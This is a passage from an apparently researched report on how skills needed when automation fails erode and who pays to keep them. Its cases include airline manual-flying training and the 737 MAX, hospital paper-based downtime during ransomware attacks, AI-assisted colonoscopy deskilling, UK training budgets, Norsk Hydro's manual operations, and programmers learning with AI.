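Airlines have sometimes moved quickly without a binding rule. After the Colgan crash, the FAA inspected 85 airlines to see whether they had a system for retraining pilots who performed badly in training. Some had none when the inspections began in June 2009, but by January 2010 all of them had at least part of one. The inspectors had no new rule to enforce, though everyone knew that Congress was paying attention. When the FAA issued the 2013 rule, its head, Huerta, gave a speech, *Pilot Training Rule*, in which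 he asked airlines to go beyond the rule voluntarily.

### How the regulator checked manual skill

Requiring pilots to practise certain manoeuvres does not ensure that they can fly competently by hand in general. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no way to tell how often pilots flew by hand. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but nobody had analysed data across the industry to confirm it. Only two of the nine randomly selected airlines that the auditors visited had analysed their own data.

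Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation available and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its senior managers told the auditors that its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. The policy therefore came close to a ban on manual flying, although its wording resembled the FAA's own advice to fly manually when appropriate.

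None of the initial simulator programmes at the nine airlines specified how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand. Tests did not reliably make pilots fly by hand either. One pilot authorised to conduct evaluations for the FAA said most candidates switch on the autopilot as soon as they can, because it lowers the chance of a mistake that the examiner would mark down.

Pilots are also poor judges of their own skill. The auditors describe a 2010 test in which 30 experienced airline pilots flew manoeuvres with only basic instruments. On a five-point scale where 4 was the FAA's standard, they averaged 3.2 on take-offs and 2.4 on holding patterns, although 80% said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The test was small, but it suggests that an airline cannot rely on its pilots to say whether they are in practice.

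Competition is only one of the pressures against manual flying. By the time of the audit, the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 satellite-based procedures that depend on automation, because they save fuel and let more aircraft use the same airspace. Aircraft also need an autopilot to fly with the closer vertical spacing now used above 29,000 feet. An airline with no rivals would still have to follow these procedures, so its pilots would get less practice flying manually.

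The auditors recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual training, and measures of how well they monitor the aircraft. The FAA agreed to the first recommendation and pointed to its 2013 rule. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the rule provided enough practice. The FAA refused to base training on measures of monitoring, but promised guidance by January 2017. Both recommendations were unresolved when the audit appeared.

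Since then the FAA has mostly issued advice. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov's proposal for a new training programme, lists a 2017 safety alert on manual proficiency and a November 2022 advisory circular on managing the flight path. Both describe what the FAA considers good practice, but neither is binding, so an airline can still tell its pilots to use the autopilot whenever possible.

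### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how competition can reduce training without any airline cutting its own budget. The MAX was an updated 737, and Boeing wanted pilots of the previous model to be able to switch to it after a computer-based course, with no simulator time. This was a selling point because airlines would avoid the cost of simulator sessions and could assign the same crews to both models.

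Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines changed how it handled, and left it out of the pilots' manuals.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing's contract with Southwest promised a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if regulators required simulator training. In 2013, an internal Boeing email warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing therefore had a commercial reason to make MCAS seem less new than it was.

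The discount was far larger than the cost of the simulator training. Suppose an airline buys 100 of the aircraft for its 1,000 pilots. One four-hour session for every pilot would cost about $1.8 million at the prices assumed earlier, while the discount would cost Boeing at least $100 million. Even if lost flying time and travel made the training ten times as expensive, the discount would still be more than five times as large. Southwest may have valued the freedom to swap crews between models far more than the simulator hours. It may also have wanted a penalty large enough to make Boeing keep its promise.

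Boeing also put pressure on airlines that wanted more training. Lion Air, whose aircraft later crashed in Indonesia, had considered simulator training, but Boeing staff persuaded it that this was unnecessary. The 737's chief technical pilot wrote, about a simulator requirement, that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". Prosecutors later charged him with defrauding Boeing's airline customers, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. If one airline had insisted on the training, regulators and other customers might have asked why others did without it.

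In January 2020, while the 737 MAX was grounded worldwide, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. Later that year, the FAA made the training a condition of the aircraft's return to service.

The report's conclusions about Boeing's culture and the FAA's failures are those of the committee's Democratic majority staff, who wrote it. They drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The most damaging material comes from Boeing's own documents, which makes the account of the training policy hard to dismiss as partisan. Boeing has maintained that the certification complied with FAA regulations. In response to the report, it said it had made mistakes, learned hard lessons from the accidents and cooperated fully with the committee.

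We can't be sure that simulator training would have prevented the crashes. The central problem was a design that let one faulty sensor trigger the MCAS software, and a session that did not cover MCAS would not have prepared pilots for it. The simulators of the time also did not reproduce the aircraft's behaviour accurately. But a serious review of what pilots needed to practise might have forced Boeing to explain MCAS to them.

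If two aircraft handle alike, a pilot gains little from learning the second one from scratch, and the FAA's 2013 rule let airlines save money in such cases. With the 737 MAX, however, Boeing knew the most about how the plane differed from earlier 737s, and it stood to lose at least $1 million per aircraft on one contract if regulators decided those differences mattered.

### Profits and accidents

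If airlines cut safety when money is tight, less profitable airlines should have more accidents. Economists have tested this repeatedly, with conflicting results. Devra Golbe's *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986) found no significant relationship. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with more accidents and incidents, particularly at smaller airlines. Rose compared accidents with earlier profits, which reduces the risk that the association arose because accidents lowered profits.

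In *Perils and Profits* (2013), Peter Madsen proposed a reason for the disagreement. He found that airlines close to their profit targets were the most likely to have accidents and incidents. A manager who has nearly met a target may be tempted to save a little on safety to reach it, whereas one who is far below it cannot close the gap that way. If he is right, a study that fits a straight line to profit and safety could show a positive relationship, a negative one or none, depending on which airlines it includes.

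Serious accidents are also too rare for these tests to detect a modest effect. Suppose weak airlines and strong ones each do half the flying, and the weak ones have 20% more accidents. A study would need about 950 accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The FAA cites NTSB records of 414 accidents of every kind at US airlines from 2001 to 2010, so at that rate the study would need 23 years of data. Only 26 of those accidents were classed as major, so a study of major accidents alone would need more than 360 years of data to detect the 20% difference, and about 28 years to detect a doubling of the accident rate.

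Researchers can count more events by including minor incidents, as Rose did, but many of these are unrelated to how well pilots fly by hand. None of the three studies measures training. A struggling airline might have more accidents because it flies older aircraft, delays maintenance, hires less experienced crews or serves more difficult airports. Rose's result makes it more plausible that financial pressure damages safety, especially at small airlines, but it does not show that those airlines cut manual practice.

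### What airlines do now

In late 2025 the training specialist Sunjoo Advani presented a survey of manual flying at just over 20 airlines, prepared with an FAA expert. About 30% of the airlines admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly by hand, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). About 17% trained manual flying only in simulators. All the European respondents said they trained it both in simulators and on ordinary flights and knew how proficient their pilots were, though Advani doubted some of these answers.

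The survey is too weak to support the word "crisis". It covered so few airlines that 30% is about seven of them, and the respondents were heads of training and chief pilots, who were partly judging their own work. Some of the most striking observations come from outside the survey. At one airline, 25% to 30% of pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, which suggests poor technique even though the landings were not necessarily bad. Advani also describes a senior instructor who struggled to fly straight and level when someone switched off the aircraft's computer assistance.

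Respondents explained that pilots don't practise because many airlines discourage manual flying on passenger flights, and some prohibit it. Airlines also collect data from every flight and flag unusual ones, so pilots worry that a slightly untidy manual approach will make them look incompetent. Less experienced pilots tend to practise less.

Some airlines discourage pilots from flying approaches by hand on clear days for reasons unrelated to the price of training, since the practice requires no simulator, extra salary or time off the schedule. They seem to worry about the small immediate risk of a mistake with passengers aboard, which a manager can see in the flight data long before anyone notices the gradual loss of skill. This is consistent with Rasmussen's account of safety eroding through decisions that look reasonable to each department. It doesn't require competition, and a profitable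 airline with no rivals might also discourage manual flying.

An airline may be right to avoid the risk. The earlier deaths from practice spins suggest that practising with passengers on board is hard to justify if a simulator teaches the same skill. Advani thinks that simulators are too forgiving because they lack real weather, traffic, tiredness and surprise, and that pilots gain confidence only by flying the real aircraft. But he was reluctant to make manual practice compulsory. The FAA recommends giving pilots more opportunities and avoiding policies that are "overly prescriptive", while its European counterpart, in guidance from June 2025, asks pilots to assess the risks before they fly by hand.

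### Who pays for the simulator time

Airlines have recently moved some training costs to new pilots. PSA Airlines, a regional subsidiary of American Airlines, told its cadets in late July 2026 that it would no longer pay for a course they must complete before starting work, according to *PSA Airlines shifts pilot training costs as US shortage eases* (2026), which cites another report without naming it. American has also paused its cadet programme, and other airlines have stopped accepting applicants to theirs.

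The course prepares pilots for the airline transport certificate that US first officers need, and it includes simulator time. PSA has changed who pays for the training but has not cut the amount, since every recruit must still take the course.

The timing fits Becker's theory fairly well, since the certificate is useful at any US airline. Regional airlines pay less than the large airlines and were losing candidates to them when pilots were scarce, so they had to offer recruits what was in effect a signing bonus by paying for the course. Now that the shortage seems to be easing, they can fill their posts without it.

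This probably does little harm to pilots' skill, but it may reduce the number of pilots. Flight training already costs candidates six-figure sums, and someone who can't borrow the money for one more course may choose another career, even if they would have been a good pilot. An airline won't notice while it has more applicants than jobs, but it may when the next shortage arrives and too few pilots have been trained.

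## Hospitals: downtime drills, spare staff and tight budgets

An airline can usually ground its aircraft when its systems fail, but a hospital still has patients to care for. Its staff switch to downtime procedures, doing on paper, by phone or on foot what the computers normally do. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals that researchers could check, according to *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. Most of the affected services were back within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than two days. Cyberattacks that force hospitals into downtime procedures last much longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* gives an average of more than 24 days and a cost of $10 million, though it takes both figures from an earlier source.

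### Working on paper

A hospital's electronic record system stores notes, sends doctors' orders to the pharmacy or laboratory, returns test results, and lets nurses scan a drug to check that it is the right one for the patient. When the system fails, staff have to do all of this by hand.

The University of Mississippi Medical Center (UMMC) worked this way for nine days in February 2026 after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. On one ward, staff kept each patient's chart in a binder and flipped a sheet upward when a doctor changed an order (UMMC, 2026). A nurse then verified the order and noted when it was complete, and the ward's pharmacist double-checked prescriptions by hand. The ward needed extra people to keep up with the paperwork.

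After a ransomware attack in 2020, radiologists at a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network viewed images on the scanner's console, wrote reports on paper and saved images to discs, according to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*. When the network came back, staff had to send the images to the archive manually and dictate the reports again.

Paper records can't replace every digital system in a hospital. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes a French hospital that cancelled operations because it could not verify that its instruments were sterile without its digital records. Staff elsewhere reported that pagers, door systems and the tubes that carry specimens stopped working, and that they lost track of patients when bed monitoring failed. Some of these reports come from social media, so they are evidence of what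 can go wrong but not of how often it does.

### Five weeks at Ascension

Ascension, a Catholic non-profit with 140 hospitals, discovered a ransomware attack on 8 May 2024. On 14 June, 37 days later, it announced that it had restored electronic records across its network. Ascension said its care teams were "trained for these kinds of disruptions", but a pharmacy officer at another health system told KFF Health News that most hospitals' downtime plans cover one to three days.

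Training seems to have varied a lot between staff. A neonatal nurse who had worked at his Wichita hospital for two decades said he had received none. At Saint Agnes, Ascension's hospital in Baltimore, the neonatal nurse Nichol Horvat told The Baltimore Banner that she and her colleagues had trained for outages lasting hours. They created a shared spreadsheet of each infant's drugs. On every shift for four weeks, they checked it, printed it and faxed it to the pharmacy, though Horvat had never used a fax machine before.

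The spreadsheet seems to have worked, but other improvised procedures failed. The Saint Agnes laboratory lost track of a baby's blood culture for almost four hours and nearly threw it away. The Wichita nurse said confusing paperwork almost led him to give a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic. An emergency doctor in Detroit said a man was put on a ventilator after receiving a narcotic meant for someone else. A nurse at another Michigan hospital said a woman died after staff waited four hours for laboratory results that never arrived.

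Many of these clinicians spoke anonymously, and privacy law prevented reporters from checking their accounts against medical records. Ascension declined to discuss the claims but said its staff continued to provide good care. Even if all the accounts are accurate, they aren't enough to tell how many more mistakes than usual the hospitals made.

Lisa Watson, an intensive care nurse in Wichita, had used paper charts for about half her career, so she was among the best prepared for the outage. But she told KFF Health News that hospitals used to have systems for getting paper orders to other departments quickly, and "those have all gone away". A hospital's ability to work on paper therefore depends partly on the organisation as well as on individual skill. A refresher course in paper charting would not have helped Watson much unless the laboratory and pharmacy had practised receiving her orders.

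Hospitals seem to cope better with outages when staff still remember the old methods. Romania took more than 100 hospitals offline during a cyberattack in February 2024. According to Business Today's *No screens, no systems*, some doctors there thought it helped that the shift to digital records was recent, because people remembered how to work without them. Most hospitals were nearly back to normal within five days and reported no deaths or serious harm. They also had fairly recent backups, so memory was only part of the reason.

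That kind of memory disappears when people retire, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators. *A resilient workforce* reports that during an attack on the Irish health service, many staff who had always worked on computers had to learn paper records from more experienced colleagues. UMMC in Mississippi had the same problem in 2026. Its *VC Notes Archive* (2026) describes a "steep learning curve" for many staff, though UMMC's head considered the transition effective. UMMC's doctors had drilled for working without computers, according to Lyngaas (2026) in *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi*. The drills helped UMMC keep treating inpatients and emergencies, but it still closed all 35 of its clinics.

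### What the outages cost

The attack cost Ascension roughly $1 billion. Ascension (2024) reported a recurring loss of $79 million for the ten months before the attack and an operating loss of $1.8 billion for the full year, including $402 million of one-off items. Subtracting the one-off items and the earlier loss leaves a loss of about $1.3 billion for May and June. The Bond Buyer reports a lower estimate from the rating agency Fitch, which attributed about $1 billion to the attack and a separate incident at a company that processes patient claims.

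Ascension's patients came back quickly. HealthLeaders reports that volumes at its existing facilities fell by 8% to 12% in May and June, but were within 1.5% of the previous year's level in the following quarter. By that measure, Ascension did not suffer the lasting loss of business that might teach a hospital to prepare better. Patients rarely know how well a hospital can work with paper records, and ambulances usually take them to a nearby one.

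UMMC's nine-day disruption cost much less. The Winona Times' *UMMC revenue tumbled after February cyberattack* reports that the hospital delayed about 650 operations and that its revenue for the month was $34.2 million below a budget of $194.1 million. Managers expected to recover much of that by rescheduling operations and entering the charges that staff had recorded on paper. The hospital can't bill for treatment that nobody wrote down, so good paper records increase the revenue it can recover.

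### What readiness costs, and who pays

Most of the cost of a drill is staff time, as it was for the maternity drills in Bristol. Binders, printed forms and a few spare printers cost much less. Neither Ascension's financial results nor its nurses' accounts show how much it had been spending on drills, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the scale.

If each of Ascension's 134,000 employees spent four hours a year on downtime drills, at an average cost of $50 an hour, the drills would cost about $27 million a year. If a $1 billion attack came every 20 years on average, Ascension's expected loss would be $50 million a year, and the drills would have to prevent more than half of it to pay for themselves. If attacks came every ten years, preventing 27% would be enough. Limiting the drills to clinical staff would reduce their cost, and counting harm to patients as well as Ascension's own losses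 would increase their estimated value.

Employing 2% more people at the same hourly rate would cost about $279 million a year, ten times as much as the drills. Over the ten months before the attack, that would have increased Ascension's loss from $79 million to more than $300 million.

Drills also compete for money with faster ways of restoring the computers. *When all computers shut down*, an account of a ransomware attack on a general hospital, reports that restoring records, laboratory systems and imaging mattered most for returning to normal. It also recommends simulating a shutdown. If better backups would cut an outage from five weeks to one, they might prevent more harm than drills for a five-week outage, but staff would still have to work by hand for the remaining week.

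Health insurers, including Medicare, pay hospitals mainly for treating patients. Their rates have to cover overheads in general, but a hospital gets the same amount for an operation whether or not its staff have practised working without computers. It therefore pays for drills out of its own margin, except where arrangements such as the malpractice insurance discounts for simulation training help with the cost.

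After an attack, more organizations share the cost. The University of Vermont's health network had $30 million of insurance for a 2020 attack that cost it more than $63 million, according to Insurance Journal (2021), so it bore at least half the loss itself. Becker's Hospital Review links about $1 billion in advance payments from Medicare and some commercial insurers to the disruption at Ascension and the claims processor Change Healthcare. An advance helps a hospital pay its bills while its own billing is down, but it does not pay for preparation.

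A cyberattack on one hospital can also harm other hospitals and their patients. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* found that neighbouring emergency departments suffered too. This externality gives hospitals a shared interest in one another's readiness. When KFF Health News reported on Ascension in 2024, US hospitals had no federal obligation to prepare for cyberattacks that disable their electronic systems. Industry lobbyists argued that mandates or penalties would reduce what hospitals could spend on protecting themselves.

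### Tight budgets and staffing

Ascension was under heavy financial pressure before the attack. It had an operating loss of $3.0 billion the year before and was improving its results partly by controlling costs. In the ten months to April 2024, revenue grew by 5.2% and expenses by only 0.5%. Ascension has no shareholders, so the pressure did not come from investors wanting a dividend. This does not show that Ascension cut its drills, but a manager looking for savings in those months would have had good reason to cut them.

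Studies of US hospitals suggest that financial trouble does some harm to patients, though estimates of the harm differ. William Encinosa and Didem Bernard's *Hospital Finances and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2005) examined major surgery in Florida from 1996 to 2000 and found more adverse events at hospitals whose profit margins had fallen. Gloria Bazzoli and colleagues' *Hospital financial condition and the quality of patient care* (2008) used six years of data from 11 states and found a weaker relationship than earlier research had suggested. Neither measured how well staff could work without computers, and a struggling hospital can harm patients in other ways, such as by putting off repairs.

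*Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* provides more direct evidence about the effects of nurse shortages. This retrospective study of 138,133 adults on general wards compared each day's staffing with the ward's own average. Each day a patient spent with fewer registered nurses than average raised the hazard of death by 3% (95% confidence interval 1% to 5%). About 4.1% of the patients died in hospital, so one such day would raise a typical patient's risk to roughly 4.2%. The hazard was 5% higher on days when admissions per nurse were more than 25% above usual.

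The study also found higher mortality when nursing assistants were scarce and when they were plentiful. The second result is hard to explain if extra staff only make patients safer, but wards may call in assistants when patients are sicker than the records show. Rubbo, Saville and colleagues (2023) warn in *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England* that studies of a single profession may overestimate that profession's effect, because other staff matter too. They looked at several staff groups together across 138 hospital trusts.

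If the 3% is roughly right, spare nurses benefit a hospital even on ordinary days. That makes them easier to justify than drills, which cost less but are useless until something fails. The 3% would also mean that an outage harms patients by taking nurses away from them. Many Saint Agnes units moved nurses to paperwork during the attack, when about a quarter of hospital nursing posts in Maryland were already vacant. In Wichita, Watson said nurses had asked for more staff and management had not listened.

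### Endoscopists after routine AI use

Hospitals now also have to worry that staff will lose skills while the machines are working. The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI marks suspicious areas on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma.

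The study was observational and used existing records. It compared examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres did without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

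Other explanations are more plausible. The centres did not assign patients to the two periods at random, and the review lists seasonal variation, trends over time and changes in the mix of patients as possible causes. For example, if staff tended to use the AI on patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the remaining examinations would have found fewer adenomas even if the doctors were as skilled as before. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for some differences, but they could adjust only for what the records contained.

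Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted examinations that found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres. Recording polyps by size is easier than recording adenomas because it needs no laboratory test. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

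| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a growth, before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | not compared | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure to it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors were less likely to find a growth after exposure. In Norway, neither group changed significantly. The Norwegian and Polish results conflict less than they seem to, because the interval for experienced Norwegian doctors extends down to 0.76. That would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, close to the drop in Poland. The Norwegian result is also compatible with a small improvement.

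Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If the effect wears off once doctors stop using AI, both results could be right. A doctor who uses AI one day may be less attentive without it the next, more from habit than from lost ability. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

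The Norwegian study had no comparison group that never used AI, and its seven inexperienced doctors were learning throughout, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of those seven performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. Of all 13 doctors, six did worse at the end than at the start, five did better, and two were unchanged.

Two other studies also found no harm. Pedersen and colleagues describe one by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, though it was again difficult to separate AI's effect from ordinary learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned with AI did better in later examinations, but the study included only six endoscopists. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review,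 calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair. The Polish result is a good reason to keep measuring doctors' performance without AI, but it is not enough to establish how much skill they lose or for how long.

In a survey of US health workers published in June 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). This fear might make them willing to practise, but it doesn't show that they have lost any skill. Airline pilots turned out to be poor judges of their own manual flying, and doctors may be no better at judging their own skills.

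### Practising without the machine

Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". One approach is for doctors to do some examinations unaided, as the Polish doctors did on days when the AI was unavailable. In colonoscopy this takes almost no extra time. A randomised trial, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, found that inspecting the bowel took a median of 7.5 minutes with AI and 7.6 without. Other studies found that AI makes the inspection slightly longer. A hospital that required unaided work for a fifth of examinations could therefore treat as many patients as before.

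How many more growths doctors would miss by practising without AI depends on their experience. Inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a growth in 39.5% of examinations with AI, compared with 31.9% before they had it. If they did a fifth of their work unaided, they would find growths in about 1.5 fewer patients per 100 examinations. For experienced doctors, neither the Norwegian study nor the randomised trial found any benefit from AI, so unaided practice would do their patients little or no harm. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents cancer, so it is hard to estimate how much harm even the inexperienced doctors' missed growths would cause.

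Pedersen and colleagues suggest giving AI mainly to trainees and early-career doctors, who benefit most. That would protect the existing experts' skill at no obvious cost, but the less experienced doctors would be learning while using AI. The few studies of trainees so far are mildly reassuring. A hospital could also take the AI away for about 100 examinations, as the Norwegian researchers did, and check whether the doctor's detection rate had changed. Unlike flight simulator sessions, these examinations would serve real patients and require no extra staff time.

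Paper records are a harder case because working without computers is slower and riskier for patients. Hospitals occasionally have to switch their systems off for maintenance, and they could use those hours as drills. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a 90-minute shutdown at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. Staff issued 22 prescriptions for drugs, laboratory tests and other examinations, and each took nearly 19 minutes on average to carry out.

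But the hospital chose 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning, when few doctors were ordering anything, and gave every department advance notice. Staff also used a backup computer program instead of paper. This was sensible for patients, but it gave day staff no practice, and night staff very little, for an attack that also disables the backup. A more realistic drill would take place on a weekday afternoon, with staff carrying mock orders by hand to the laboratory and pharmacy while real orders continued on the computer. The hospital would need extra people on duty to run both at once.

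## Other employers: training budgets, manual fallback and AI

Outside airlines and hospitals, no regulator tells most employers how often their staff must practise. If competition erodes skill, the effect might appear in these employers' training budgets. Britain has unusually good figures on training because its government has surveyed employers nationwide about it since 2011.

### Training budgets

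British employers spent £53.0 billion on training in 2024, according to the Department for Education's *Employer Skills Survey*. That was 18.5% less in real terms than in 2011. Employment grew in the meantime, so spending per employee fell further, by 29.5% to £1,700. The decline began before 2011. The Learning and Work Institute's *Falling short* (2025) puts spending per employee at £2,634 in 2005.

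| | 2011 | 2017 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending, 2024 prices | £65.1bn | £63.9bn | £59.0bn | £53.0bn |
| Share of staff who received training | 55% | 62% | 60% | 63% |
| Days per person trained | 7.8 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Days per employee | about 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Employers now train a larger share of their staff than in 2011, but for less time. Training days per employee fell by about 16%, which explains only half of the fall in spending per employee. The other half came from each day becoming cheaper, largely because training moved online. Evans, Davies and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding employer investment in skills* that 88% of training days were online in 2022, up from 67% in 2015. They estimate that employers would have spent £3.8 billion more in 2022 without that shift. An online course may be enough to teach staff a new expenses system, but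 it can't teach them to run a furnace by hand.

Recessions reduce training spending much less than one might expect. *Training in the Recession* (Felstead, Green and Jewson, 2013) used a 2009 survey of more than 79,000 employers. About 13% of workplaces, or roughly one in five of those that trained anybody, said the recession had made them cut training spending per head. Around half reported no change. Total training spending in England was only 5% lower in real terms in 2009 than in 2007.

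Training hours followed a similar pattern. The average for people receiving any training fell from 15.8 hours in 1995 to 13.5 in 2005 and 12.4 in 2010, but the fall paused between 2009 and 2010, partly because the law, customers and the work require some training whatever the state of the economy. New entrants were less protected. *The Impact of the 2008-9 Recession* found that the number of people in apprenticeships dropped substantially during 2009, while training in general continued to decline slowly.

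Legally required training seems to be holding up better than the rest. Of the employers that trained anyone in 2024, 74% provided health and safety training, up from 71% in 2022. Workers in England also name safety or first aid as the main subject of their training more often than any other specific subject. If employers have protected this training while cutting total spending, spending on optional training must have fallen by a larger percentage than the total. The surveys don't split spending by subject, so the size of any such fall is unknown.

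Competition explains only part of this. Felstead and colleagues found that the employers that cut training in the recession tended to compete on price, while those selling high-quality products were more likely to increase it. But training spending in public administration has fallen by more than half in real terms since 2017, even though government departments and councils have no rivals. Evans and colleagues note that manufacturers face more competition than public services do, yet give each trainee more days of training. They also found no clear relationship between staff turnover and training, which counts against the idea that employers cut training mainly because rivals poach their staff. They give more weight to slow growth and low investment, since a firm that isn't expanding or buying new equipment has less need for new skills.

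Construction is an exception. Its employers pay a training levy, so a firm can't save the money by training less than its rivals. The share of staff trained and the days per trainee have both changed little since 2011, and Evans and colleagues think the levy is the likely reason. But spending per employee was still lower in 2024 than in 2017.

These surveys count all training, little of which concerns working without automation. A firm could halve its budget by dropping leadership courses without reducing its operators' ability to work without automation, or it could keep its budget and spend all of it on teaching people to use AI.

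### Norsk Hydro

On 19 March 2019 a ransomware attack locked 35,000 people out of the computer network at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. Hydro switched to manual operation "as far as possible" (Meyer, *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by ‘Extensive Cyber-Attack’*, 2019).

That worked better in some parts of the business than in others. According to Hydro's *2019: Cyber-attack on Hydro*, the parts of the company that refine ore, smelt and roll metal, and generate power produced close to their normal output, though with a lot of extra labour. Extruded Solutions, which pushes heated aluminium through shaped dies to make components such as window frames, was affected most.

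BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes what happened at Hydro's largest plant, in Cressona, Pennsylvania. Hydro owns more than 50,000 dies, and operators rely on software to identify the right one for each order. Without the software, technicians did not know what to make. Staff phoned customers and asked them to text their orders or send them to personal email accounts. The plant manager set up old computers from a storeroom to print the orders, and salespeople put on safety gear and carried the paper to the plant floor.

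At Magnor in Norway, pensioners who lived nearby came back to help print and sort orders. Some of the people with the fallback skills had retired, as Bainbridge expected, but they were still available. A firm whose former staff had moved away or died would not have had their help.

Hydro had planned for parts of the attack. It had tested its defences and bought insurance, and a worker in Hungary followed a written procedure when he took the whole network offline. The company improvised most of what came next:

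- It was two days from payday in Brazil, so Hydro copied the previous month's wages for 5,000 people and removed those who had left. Its chief information officer thought the result was about 90% accurate.
- Cressona could not pay suppliers electronically, so the manager found an old fax machine in a closet. Suppliers that still owned one got their money first.
- Magnor lost the software for its production line. A similar plant in Denmark sent a copy on a flash drive, and months later the Norwegians were still using it in Danish.
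- Three weeks after the attack, Hydro had four working PCs in the whole of the United States.

Estimates of the attack's cost rose as the year went on. Insurance Journal reported an early figure of up to 450 million Norwegian kroner ($52 million) for the first quarter. Hydro's annual report put the total at 650 to 750 million, mainly from lost sales, according to BTW Media. The company's page about the incident later gave about 800 million. Hydro's revenue that year was about 150 billion kroner, or 410 million a day, so the attack cost about two days' revenue. Some executives had feared the attack would sink the company.

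Nobody has estimated how much of that difference came from working by hand. If manual work preserved the equivalent of one week's sales for the whole company, and Hydro keeps 20% of each sale after paying for materials and energy, the benefit would be about 570 million kroner, nearly as much as the attack cost. Both inputs are guesses, but they suggest that being able to work by hand for a few days can pay for many years of practice at a company this size.

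The case is a limited test of manual skill, however, because the attack hit office computers and the flow of orders, and there is no sign that it spread through the systems controlling the furnaces. Operators mostly had to replace missing information, and few had to do a machine's job. Hydro also had no spare staff for emergencies. Its employees worked overtime and weekends and took on unfamiliar jobs, which they could do for weeks but probably not for a year.

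In September 2025, a ransomware attack similarly stopped the Japanese brewer Asahi from processing orders and shipments by computer in Japan. Staff took orders on paper and by fax. The breweries were making beer again within days, but the manual system could handle only part of the usual volume, and shops and bars ran short. Taking orders on paper needs little skill, but taking all of them that way needs far more people than the company employs, so spare staff or a simpler backup system would probably help a firm like this more than practice.

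### Programmers learning with AI

Hydro's older staff had once worked without the software, but many programmers starting out today will never work without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when people use AI while learning something new.

The experiment involved 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it and were told to work as fast as possible. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI.

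The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.010). Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, while 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15, but the conclusion is the same. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance. The largest gap was in debugging, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

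Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

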